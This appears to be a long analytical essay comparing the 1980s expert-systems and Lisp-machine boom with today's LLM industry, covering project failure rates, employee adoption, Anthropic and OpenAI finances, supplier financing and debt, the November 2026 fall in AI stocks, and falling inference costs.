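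*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) also criticises Standish, objecting that its definition of success measures how well managers estimate costs and dates. Under that definition, a useful program that cost twice its estimate is not a success, even though a mediocre one with a generous budget is. *A Replicated Survey of IT Software Project Failures* (El Emam and Koru, 2008) reports lower failure rates than Standish. In its 2005 and 2007 surveys, organisations cancelled 12 to 16 percent of projects, and 26 to 34 percent were either cancelled or finished unsuccessfully.

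| What failed | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Software projects, cancelled (1994) | 31 percent | Standish |
| Software projects, cancelled (2005 and 2007) | 12 to 16 percent | El Emam and Koru |
| Software projects, cancelled or unsuccessful (2005 and 2007) | 26 to 34 percent | El Emam and Koru |
| AI proofs of concept, scrapped before production | 46 percent | S&P Global |
| Custom AI pilots, no marked and sustained gain | about 75 percent | NANDA, as Wiblin reads it |
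| Agent projects, cancelled by the end of 2027 | over 40 percent (forecast) | Gartner |

The rows describe projects at different stages, which may partly explain why AI projects appear to fail more often. An ordinary software project enters these surveys after a company has decided to build something. A proof of concept comes before that decision and lets the company drop bad ideas before spending much on them. If 46 of every 100 proofs of concept were dropped and the other 54 had the failure rate that El Emam and Koru found for ordinary software, between 36 and 40 would become successful systems. That is somewhat better than the 31 percent that ISG found in full production, so the evidence is compatible with AI projects being only a little riskier than other software.

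AI pilots were failing at high rates before most companies had tried generative AI. Fortune (2025) cites a 2023 finding by the consultancy Capgemini that 88 percent of AI pilots never reached production. The Capgemini and S&P Global surveys probably measured different things, so S&P Global's lower figure of 46 percent does not necessarily show an improvement.

The cost of a trial also matters when comparing failure rates. A company in the 1980s had nothing to show until somebody had written the rules, whereas a team with an LLM can often build a first version in a few days. Suppose a company in 1985 can afford one prototype and picks an idea with an even chance of working. A company today might try ten ideas, each with a one-in-four chance. Its expected failure rate is 75 percent instead of 50, but it can expect two or three working systems, while the 1985 company has an even chance of getting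 one. A high failure rate may therefore result from cheap experiments. It is more worrying when each failure is expensive, or when companies drop systems that people had been using every day, as many did with expert systems.

### Employees who start on their own

An employee in 1985 could hardly have brought an expert system to work. Companies generally began using one through a project that management had approved, and they could stop when management lost interest. The nearest parallel from that period is the spreadsheet, which many managers began using on personal computers before their companies had a policy on either.

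LLMs have spread in a similar way. In the NANDA report, workers at more than 90 percent of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their work, often without approval, while only 40 percent of the companies had official subscriptions, according to Fortune (2025). The 90 percent is a share of companies, so it does not support Wiblin's reading that almost all workers at these companies used the tools. If one worker in ten used a chatbot, a firm with 22 employees would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one user. The figure also comes from the same small sample as the 95 percent.

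Better surveys still find a gap between workers and their employers. Allen reports that about 41 percent of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025, while about 18 percent of firms were using AI at the end of the year. Part of the gap arises because large firms are more likely to use AI and employ more people. It is fairer to compare the 41 percent with the share of employees whose firms use AI, which is 32 percent. Even if all of those employees used it, another 9 percent of workers would have to be using it at firms that reported no use. That is more than a fifth of all users, and the true share is probably higher because many people at firms that use AI don't use it themselves. This is a rough estimate, since the two surveys cover slightly different groups of workers.

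Employee-led use makes the failure of official pilots less informative. A company can cancel its custom assistant while half the department keeps drafting emails with a chatbot, and the project will count as abandoned although the technology is still in use. Employee-led use also removes one of the obstacles Gill found in the 1980s, because people who chose a tool themselves have already accepted it.

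The benefits are harder for the company to capture. The NANDA report concluded that general chatbots mainly improve individual productivity and do little for profit and loss. Wiblin objects that more productive staff ought to let a competent company sell more or hire fewer people. That is true in the long run, but a worker who finishes a report an hour early may use the hour to improve it, start something else or go home. None of these lowers the company's costs that month. An employee with a private account also can't connect an agent to the company's booking system or change how five departments share their work. Those changes need management's approval, a budget and usually a pilot.

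## Revenue, investment and who pays

AI companies already earn far more than the sellers of expert systems ever did. A customer can try an LLM for a few dollars, and the payments add up once whole departments rely on one. Defenders of the present boom often treat this revenue as the decisive difference from the 1980s. Investors can still overpay for a company with real customers, so it matters who is paying and how much others have spent because they expect revenue to grow.

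### The market for shells

Most of the roughly $1 billion that companies spent on AI in 1985 went to their own AI departments, according to the Wikipedia entry on the AI winter. Little of it reached the firms that sold expert system shells. Brad Allen remembered Inference Corporation's income as a million dollars a month, or $12 million a year. If Teknowledge, IntelliCorp and Carnegie Group had each matched that, the four best-known vendors would together have sold $48 million, about 5 percent of the total. Teknowledge may have been larger, but with 200 staff before its layoffs, it would have taken in only $20 million even at $100,000 of sales per employee.

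Investors were keener on expert systems than customers were. An analyst writing in Software Memories earned his biggest investment banking bonus for helping Teknowledge raise money. He now thinks that he and others gave the business far more attention than its size deserved.

Part of the problem was that a customer who bought a shell still had to supply the knowledge, and if the project succeeded, the customer kept the gains. At a small conference in 1984, a man from United Airlines said a system for pricing flights was bringing in more than $100 million a year. The analyst assumed he had misspoken, though others there believed him. If the figure was right, United gained about twice as much from one program as the four vendors may have sold in a year. United had built the system itself, so the vendors got none of that money.

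Shells also could not use large amounts of data. A retailer with years of sales records could turn them into rules only by hiring people to study them. In the analyst's view, this is surely why few expert systems were used in marketing. The vendors eventually looked for other things to sell. IntelliCorp moved into tools for object-oriented programming, a way of organising ordinary software, and Inference tried the same without success.

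LLM companies sell a model that already contains general knowledge, and they mostly charge by the token, so their income grows as customers find more uses for it. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based largely on the company's stock market filing, usage charges made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up the rest. Charging by use lets LLM companies share in their customers' success, which shell vendors did not. But customers who pay by the token can stop at any time, whereas those who bought a shell had paid before knowing whether it was useful.

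### Government money

Two public programmes did much to create the excitement of the 1980s. Japan's Fifth Generation project set out to build computers that ran logical rules on many processors at once. In June 1992 The New York Times reported that the government had spent more than $400 million on it and would give the software away to anyone who wanted it. The United States responded in 1983 with DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the initiative, puts the extra spending at $1 billion over ten years.

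Judging by these sums, governments probably did not pay for most of the 1980s bubble, although Haigh calls it government-funded. Spread evenly over a decade, the two programmes cost about $140 million a year, or a seventh of what companies spent on AI in 1985. Britain and the European Community added more, but much of the public money everywhere went to chips and computers rather than expert systems. Governments had more influence as early customers and promoters of AI than as funders. Fear of Japan gave American companies a reason to start AI groups, and public contracts made demand look stronger to vendors than it was, as Allen recalled.

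American government funding began to fall in 1987, when Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He thought expert systems were merely clever programming, and he cut the AI budget sharply. The cuts coincided with the slump, but the market for Lisp machines was collapsing that same year for other reasons, and losing some public contracts could not have stopped large companies from spending their own money. The Japanese project ended five years later, too late to have caused the slump.

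Today, early funding comes mainly from private investors, lenders, chipmakers and cloud companies, which rent out computing power. These funders can also withdraw, and they have far more at stake.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Its revenue for 2025 was $4.585 billion, and companies must have the annual figures in such a filing audited. The 2026 figures are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The table gives revenue, spending on computing, and the operating result, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business. Some figures for the first two quarters come from subtracting or dividing published totals.

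| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Even with them, it would have broken even if the short-term computing had cost 12 percent less. Revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

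The headline loss was much larger. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued convertible notes to investors, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accountants treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Over the same nine months, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

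OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and statements to investors. It told investors that revenue rose nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. With share-based pay included, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80 percent more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion next year, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

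### Run rates and gross revenue

AI companies often quote a run rate, which is the revenue of a short period extended to a full year. A company that takes in $4 billion of revenue in November has a run rate of $48 billion, even if its monthly revenue was half as much in the spring and it will lose customers in January. A fast-growing business has a run rate higher than its revenue for the past year, which is one reason companies like to quote it. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October, although the company had recorded $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

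A company's revenue run rate is a poor basis for a forecast because it can change greatly within a month. Nobody regulates how companies calculate it. OpenAI adds its income from current subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). In October it reported a run rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion below what it had told investors a month before (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

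Even ordinary revenue figures are hard to compare, because Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through cloud companies differently (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). Anthropic reports gross revenue, so when a customer buys a dollar's worth of tokens through a cloud company, it records the whole dollar as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost. OpenAI reports net revenue, which includes only the part it receives, about 20 cents by Patience's estimate. Accounting rules permit both methods, and profit is the same either way.

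Counting revenue before cloud companies take their share exaggerates Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but Anthropic would probably still be ahead on a net basis. Nearly half of its revenue passes through cloud companies, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Suppose the share is exactly half and the cloud companies keep a quarter of each dollar. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would then be $14.9 billion instead of $17.0 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI's. The lead would almost disappear only if the cloud companies kept 80 cents of each dollar, as Microsoft does with OpenAI, according to Patience's figures.

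### Two shares of national output

Comparing dollar figures from 1985 with today's requires adjusting for inflation and economic growth, and dividing by national output does both. The United States produced about $4.3 trillion of goods and services in 1985, so $1 billion was roughly 0.02 percent of that. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of AI companies and investment, puts the current capital spending of four large technology companies (money for long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers) at 2.44 percent of US output. With output at around $32 trillion, that is close to $780 billion a year.

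By these figures, the present boom is about a hundred times as large, but the two figures measure different things. The 1985 figure is an estimate of what many companies spent on AI, including knowledge engineers' salaries. The 2026 figure covers everything that four companies built or bought, including Amazon's warehouses and data centres that run no AI, but leaves out salaries and the spending of every other company. Some of the money also goes to other countries, whose output is not in the calculation.

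Corporate AI investment in 2024 is a fairer comparison. The $252 billion that Senator cites was about 0.9 percent of US output, roughly 40 times the share in 1985. That figure includes takeovers of existing companies, which don't fund new research or equipment, and spending has risen a great deal since. By any of these measures, the economy is far more exposed to LLMs than it ever was to expert systems. Most people outside the $1 billion expert systems industry didn't notice its collapse, but a sudden halt to $780 billion of construction and equipment orders would be hard to miss.

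### What the revenue proves

Anthropic earned about $184 million in an average day of the third quarter, probably more than the four shell vendors earned in three years. This is strong evidence against one version of the comparison, in which customers try LLMs, find little use for them and leave. It is weaker evidence against Kaplan's view that his old company and today's AI industry both rest on incorrect assumptions, because a firm can sell a great deal at prices too low to ever pay for its investments.

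Most of Inference's early adopters did not come back, but Anthropic's customers have been spending more. In September, companies that had been customers a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then, and companies rarely do that with a product they are about to drop. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the year, though the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, so losing one of them would hurt revenue. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent of the revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules.

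Prices are less certain. Between the second and third quarters, lower prices on new models and discounts for large customers reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. Higher use more than made up for this, but competitors are still cutting prices. If customers can get nearly the same work from a cheaper model, strong demand may benefit them more than it benefits the company that developed the first one.

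Anthropic has signed contracts to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, with the last payments due in 2045. It owes $69.8 billion of this in the 12 months from September 2026, slightly more than a full year of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Between then and the end of 2030 it owes an average of $116 billion a year. Its customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future purchases. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay the first year's bills even if growth stopped, but it would need much higher revenue or new investors to pay the later ones.

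To recover one year's spending of $780 billion over five years, the four technology companies would need to bring in $156 billion a year from it, plus the cost of electricity, staff and borrowing. Anthropic and OpenAI together have a revenue run rate of about $130 billion, and only part of that goes to the owners of data centres. Revenue would have to grow a great deal to justify the spending, especially as next year's spending will need a return of its own. This does not show that the cloud companies are wasting the money, because they have many other customers and use some of the capacity for their own products.

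Anthropic's valuation has grown more slowly than its revenue, but its shares could still be overpriced. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, when its annual revenue run rate was $14 billion, and at $965 billion in May, when the run rate was $47 billion. At its listing in November it was worth about $1.5 trillion, with a run rate of about $80 billion. The price for each dollar of annual revenue therefore fell from $27 to $19, so investors were mostly paying for growth that had already happened. At its peak in March 2000, Cisco was worth nearly 30 times its annual sales, which were growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. But Cisco was also making a healthy profit, and its shareholders still lost most of their money.

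### Debt and suppliers that fund their customers

Part of the demand for computing comes from companies that the sellers are helping to finance. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, and its shares may rise, even though nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. The arrangement makes sense if the AI company later finds enough customers. Otherwise, the chipmaker loses both a customer and an investment.

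Google, for example, invests in Anthropic, competes with it and is one of its largest suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google. Rising valuations can also improve a supplier's results. Amazon, another investor and supplier, reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mostly from its Anthropic shares, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A fall in Anthropic's value would reverse such gains.

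How much money comes from outside the circle matters more than the size of these deals. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic received $33.2 billion from customers and spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure. Some of those customers are start-ups that depend on investors' money, but Anthropic could have paid its computing bills from sales. OpenAI's revenue covered only about 43 percent of its costs in the third quarter, and investors provided the rest. Supplier financing is a much bigger concern for a company in that position.

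Besides buying shares, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training and running LLMs, guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio data centre for OpenAI (Minevich, 2026, *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*). If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia would owe the money just as one of its largest customers was failing. Nvidia also agreed to buy any unsold capacity through 2032 from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing.

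Borrowing spreads the risk to people who never bought a share in an AI company. Minevich cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that AI-related borrowers will issue nearly $570 billion of debt in 2026, more than twice as much as last year. The Chinese study of AI companies gives a figure of over $680 billion, presumably because it counts more kinds of borrower. Lenders have begun to treat some AI borrowers as riskier than others. In October the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 rose above 16 percent, a level that usually means investors fear a default. Microsoft, Google and Amazon can pay for much of their construction with profits from other businesses, but CoreWeave cannot.

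The expert systems industry had no debts on this scale. Its closest equivalent was public money, which also didn't come from ordinary customers. When DARPA cut its AI budget, the vendors lost contracts, but few lenders stood to lose money as a result. The telephone and internet companies of the late 1990s are a better precedent. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers the money to buy their products, then lost it when those customers went bankrupt.

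Private funding has already fallen. Minevich reports that AI companies worldwide raised $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. A few enormous deals distort these totals, so the downward trend is less clear than he suggests. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May made up more than two-fifths of the second-quarter total. OpenAI's difficulty raising money is stronger evidence of a decline. It reduced the target for its latest round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November. A source close to the company told Fortune that it still has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available to spend, it would last about three years at the present rate.

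### November 2026

Shares in AI companies fell heavily in November, just as Anthropic prepared to sell its own. Nvidia lost 46 percent of its market value in the seven weeks after its record on 6 October. Much of the early fall had causes specific to Nvidia. Its directors had opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted the chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned on 12 November. A separate report described how at least $7.5 billion of the company's hardware had reached Chinese firms. Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*, calculates that the shares fell 18 percent in the five trading days to 10 November. Over the same days, shares in AMD, its main competitor, rose, and shares in the chipmaker Broadcom were flat. If investors had mainly been losing faith in demand for AI chips, all three should have fallen.

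Nvidia's results show no sign of weak demand either. On 17 November it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Data centres accounted for about 93 percent of sales. Yet the shares kept falling, and by late November the company was worth roughly $3 trillion, only about 12 times its annual profit at the latest quarter's rate. Share prices in a typical bubble are much higher relative to profits, so this low multiple suggests that investors doubted the profits would last.

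Nvidia's troubles do not fully explain the fall in AI stocks. Scripps News' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reported that stocks connected with building AI data centres fell sharply on 5 November. *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026) reports that Google's shares dropped 10.3 percent and Meta's 12.6 percent in the week after Nvidia lost its chief executive, though neither company was under investigation for selling chips to China. By 23 November, Oracle was down 48.1 percent for the year and CoreWeave 44.8 percent. Both rely heavily on borrowed money to build data centres, and Oracle lacks the hugely profitable business that larger cloud companies can fall back on.

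Baker, an economist who has long argued that AI is a bubble and welcomes its end, thinks Huang's personal ties were a smaller problem for Nvidia than the financing deals Huang arranged, which a successor may be unwilling or unable to continue. If Baker is right, the causes are hard to separate, because a scandal at Nvidia could make it harder for its customers to borrow. Demand that depended on those loans would then fall, even if people wanted to use LLMs as much as before.

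On 19 November, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record. It and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. The price rose 17 percent on the first day, then fell below $83 within a week, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026). By 4 December it was 45 percent above the offer price, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. That price valued the company at about $2.2 trillion. A price that moves so much in two weeks is weak evidence of what Anthropic is worth, but investors had plainly not abandoned AI companies as a group.

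On 4 December investors worried about demand, mostly for OpenAI's products. Forlini cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's run rate had stayed near $50 billion for two months, about 20 percent below its target, partly because customers disliked its newest model, GPT-6.2. Nvidia's shares fell 8 percent that day and CoreWeave's 12 percent, while Anthropic's barely moved. Customers who leave OpenAI for Anthropic or Google still need computing power, so their departure need not reduce total demand for it. But OpenAI has promised to pay for a large share of the data centres now under construction, and their owners cannot assume that a competitor will take over its leases at the same price.

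## Falling computing costs and specialised hardware

In the 1980s, cheaper computing helped users of expert systems but destroyed the companies that made specialised computers to run those systems. Computing from the data centres now under construction will also get cheaper. Defenders of the present boom usually count this as an advantage, since lower costs let AI companies serve more customers at a profit.

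### Lisp machines

Most American AI researchers at the time used the programming language Lisp, which stores everything, including the program itself, as lists that can grow while the program runs. This suited research programs whose size nobody could predict, but Lisp programs ran slowly on ordinary computers and needed a lot of memory. DEC's PDP-10, a common machine in AI laboratories, could address only about 262,000 memory locations, and several people usually shared it.

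A Lisp machine was a single-user computer with a processor designed to run Lisp. *Symbolics, Inc*, an MIT student paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, describes how the original design set aside four of every 32 bits as a tag. The tag showed whether the other 28 bits held a number, text or a list. The processor checked the tags as the program ran and so caught many mistakes. A programmer could also pause a program, correct it and let it continue from the same point. Russell Noftsker claimed that developers were ten times as productive on Symbolics machines as on others, but he had a commercial interest as co-founder of Symbolics, the largest maker of Lisp machines.

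Researchers from MIT founded Symbolics and a rival, Lisp Machines Inc., in 1980. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) puts the market for Lisp machines at $200 million in 1986. Symbolics had 58 percent of it, Lisp Machines Inc. 13 percent, Texas Instruments 12 percent and Xerox 9 percent.

The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in the six years to 1987, but competitors' prices were lower still. In 1988 Symbolics's main series cost between $36,000 and $125,000. Sun workstations started at $14,000, ran Lisp well enough for development and could also do other work.

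Sun's advantage came largely from volume. If a computer costs $20 million to design, a company that sells 1,000 has to recover $20,000 on each, while one that sells 50,000 has to recover only $400. A specialised processor starts out faster at its job, but as Phillips explains, general-purpose chips keep improving until they do that job just as well, and most customers then switch to the cheaper machine. Personal computers later caught up in the same way. By 1999 a general-purpose DEC processor could imitate a Symbolics machine in software about as fast as Symbolics' own chips had ever run.

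Graylin and colleagues give the company's revenue for the years when its sales collapsed:

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Symbolics' product sales fell 45 percent in two years, and extra income from training and consulting offset little more than a quarter of the decline. Many potential customers wanted only the software but could not buy it without the machine. Symbolics later sold its processor on boards that fitted into a Macintosh or a Sun, and did not switch completely to selling software until 1993.

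Symbolics filed for bankruptcy on 27 January 1993 and negotiated with at least 15 possible buyers, it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (Symbolics, 1996). In August 1995 it sold nearly all its assets for about $535,000, little more than the 1988 price of four of its best machines. Shareholders received nothing, and neither did ordinary creditors, who had claimed $11.7 million.

Graylin and colleagues mostly blame Symbolics' management for its failure. Engineers set the company's priorities, it built its own monitors, and one new generation of machines was two years late. They also link part of the fall in sales to the end of military research money for missile defence, which had paid for many Symbolics machines. But bad management at Symbolics can't explain why three other companies' Lisp machine businesses also failed. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, Xerox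 closed its Lisp spin-off in 1989, and Texas Instruments dropped its machine in 1991.

Price doesn't fully explain the decline of Lisp machines. In 1985 Xerox introduced models at $9,995 and $15,865, about what a Sun workstation cost three years later. Customers seem to have cared at least as much about what a computer could do besides run Lisp as about its price.

### Why expert systems gained so little

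The price cuts that ruined Symbolics made expert systems cheaper to run, but hardware was seldom the main expense. Replacing a $100,000 Lisp machine with a $14,000 workstation saved $86,000, enough to pay for about seven months of a knowledge engineer's time at $150,000 a year. A large system needed several engineers for years. Cheaper computers made more difference to small systems such as DuPont's, which employees built themselves on PCs.

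Software vendors benefited only if they stopped using Lisp in time. Few corporate computing departments had anyone who could program in it, and connecting a Lisp program to the company's databases took extra work. According to Phillips, vendors that moved early to standard languages, or had used them from the start, did better than those that delayed, such as Teknowledge.

Computing makes up a much larger share of the cost of generative AI than it did of expert systems. In the third quarter of 2026, it made up about 56 percent of Anthropic's operating costs. If computing had cost half as much and Anthropic had kept its own prices the same, its small operating loss would have been a profit of more than $4 billion. Competition would make it hard to keep prices the same, because other developers' costs would fall too.

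### The price of a fixed level of ability

The price of a million tokens fell 600-fold between June 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $60, and February 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, cost $0.10, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). But models differ in how many tokens they use, so the price per token is a poor guide to what a result costs.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole tests instead. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest token prices on offer, with data from April 2024 to November 2025. Their main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. They then fitted this equation:

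log(cost of the test) = a + b × (score) + c × (time in years)

The score is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The number c measures how the cost changes over time at a fixed score. With natural logarithms, a c of −1.67 means the cost falls by a factor of 5.3 each year.

| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90 percent confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 times |
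| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 times |
| Software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 times |

A factor below 1 would mean that the cost had risen, so the software result, which is based on only 13 price records, is compatible with no progress. This uncertainty matters because programming is one of the main uses companies pay for. When the researchers included every model, the falls were smaller, at 3.8 times for science, 7.0 for mathematics and 1.6 for software. On the science test, the cost of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

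Some of the savings probably came out of sellers' profits, so they benefited customers without reducing developers' costs. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so companies that offer one can't charge much more than the cost of running it. On the mathematics test, the cost of open-weight models fell 4.7-fold a year, compared with 11.7-fold for all models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference partly to stronger competition, although the ranges of the two estimates overlap.

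The research group Epoch AI reports a similar trend. In its earlier measurement, the price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls that measurement less than ideal, partly because it ignored models that reason at length, and gives a very rough figure of five to ten times a year.

The essay's example comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of them. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score. Each token cost nearly three times as much, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds. At that rate, it would fall to about a fifth in a year.

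Test scores may exaggerate how much customers save. Developers often train small models on a large model's answers, and Epoch AI warns that such models do disproportionately well on tests and seem more brittle in general. A small model may therefore match a large one's score at a lower price without doing the same work as well.

### Why bills rise anyway

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 10,000 tokens to answer a question about a contract, which costs 10 cents. A year later the price has fallen 90 percent, to $1 per million. The customer now uses an agent that reads the whole file, checks every clause and redrafts the weak ones, which takes 200,000 tokens. The task now costs 20 cents, twice as much as before. If employees also run it five times as often, the total bill is ten times the original.

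Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model scored highest on their tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. A customer who always wants the best model therefore pays more each year, although a model with last year's ability costs much less.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that many companies have wanted more capable models than last year's. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 by only about 3.4 percent. At prices falling five- to tenfold a year, customers who kept buying the same level of capability would have paid 33 to 44 percent less after one quarter. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large. Established customers were spending far more than a year earlier, so customers presumably spent most of the potential saving on newer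 models and more work.

Companies do not buy the most expensive model for everything. Data from Ramp, which handles companies' spending, show that a month after its launch, Claude Fable 5 accounted for 6 percent of the Anthropic tokens Ramp's customers bought and 11 percent of their spending on Anthropic tokens. Its tokens therefore cost about twice the average for Anthropic's other models.

Customers who can easily compare sellers mostly use cheap models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, six models handled 80 percent of the tokens in one week of August 2026. They cost $0.50 per million tokens on average, a fortieth of the price of Fable 5. OpenRouter's users are probably more sensitive to price than most large companies. But a small share of tokens can account for most of the spending. If the other 20 percent had all sold at Fable 5's price, they would have made up 91 percent of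 it.

### Nvidia's chips and Lisp machines

Nvidia, like Symbolics, sells expensive hardware for AI, but in far larger volumes. About 7,000 Lisp machines were in use worldwide by 1988. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Nvidia is a much bigger supplier. Nvidia can spread the cost of a new design over large sales, as Sun did. A start-up whose chip only runs LLMs is much closer to Symbolics' position.

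Nvidia's chips also have more uses than Lisp machines did. They grew out of graphics hardware, and people still use them for games, film effects and scientific simulation. Lisp machines could run other languages but usually had no advantage in doing so, and Noftsker admitted that a good database ran faster on a DEC computer. However, nearly all of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres, so in a slump it could not rely on gamers and scientists to replace its AI customers.

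Symbolics and Nvidia both tied software to their hardware, with different results. Symbolics wrote its whole operating system in Lisp, and customers who switched to a cheaper computer had to give up the software. Far more people were writing programs for other computers, so the tie drove customers away. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, works only with its own chips, but AI developers have written a vast amount of software for it, which makes switching to other chips expensive.

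That protection is weaker than it looks, because a few large companies buy most of the chips and can afford to rewrite their software. Coding agents are also making these rewrites cheaper, as the engineers found when they used them to move factoring programs onto graphics chips. People who buy tokens never deal with the hardware, and few would notice if a developer changed its chips.

The most serious substitutes for Nvidia's chips come from its own customers. Google designs chips called TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Google has since begun supplying them to outside customers such as Anthropic. Broadcom's third-quarter shipments had as much computing power as two million of Nvidia's H100 chips, twice the previous quarter's total.

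Symbolics lost to Sun's more general computers, whereas Google is competing with Nvidia using a more specialised chip. Specialisation can be worthwhile when one company has enough work of its own to keep hundreds of thousands of chips busy, which no buyer of Lisp machines had. A single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so a customer who switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on the same factories.

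### Open-weight models and personal devices

Open-weight models threaten the companies that develop LLMs more than they threaten Nvidia, because running them still requires chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium prices on the science test, while closed models had the best scores. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag behind closed models at six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026. If the price of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, after seven months it is between a quarter and two-fifths of its original level. A developer therefore has little time to earn back the cost of training a model before others sell similar work for much less.

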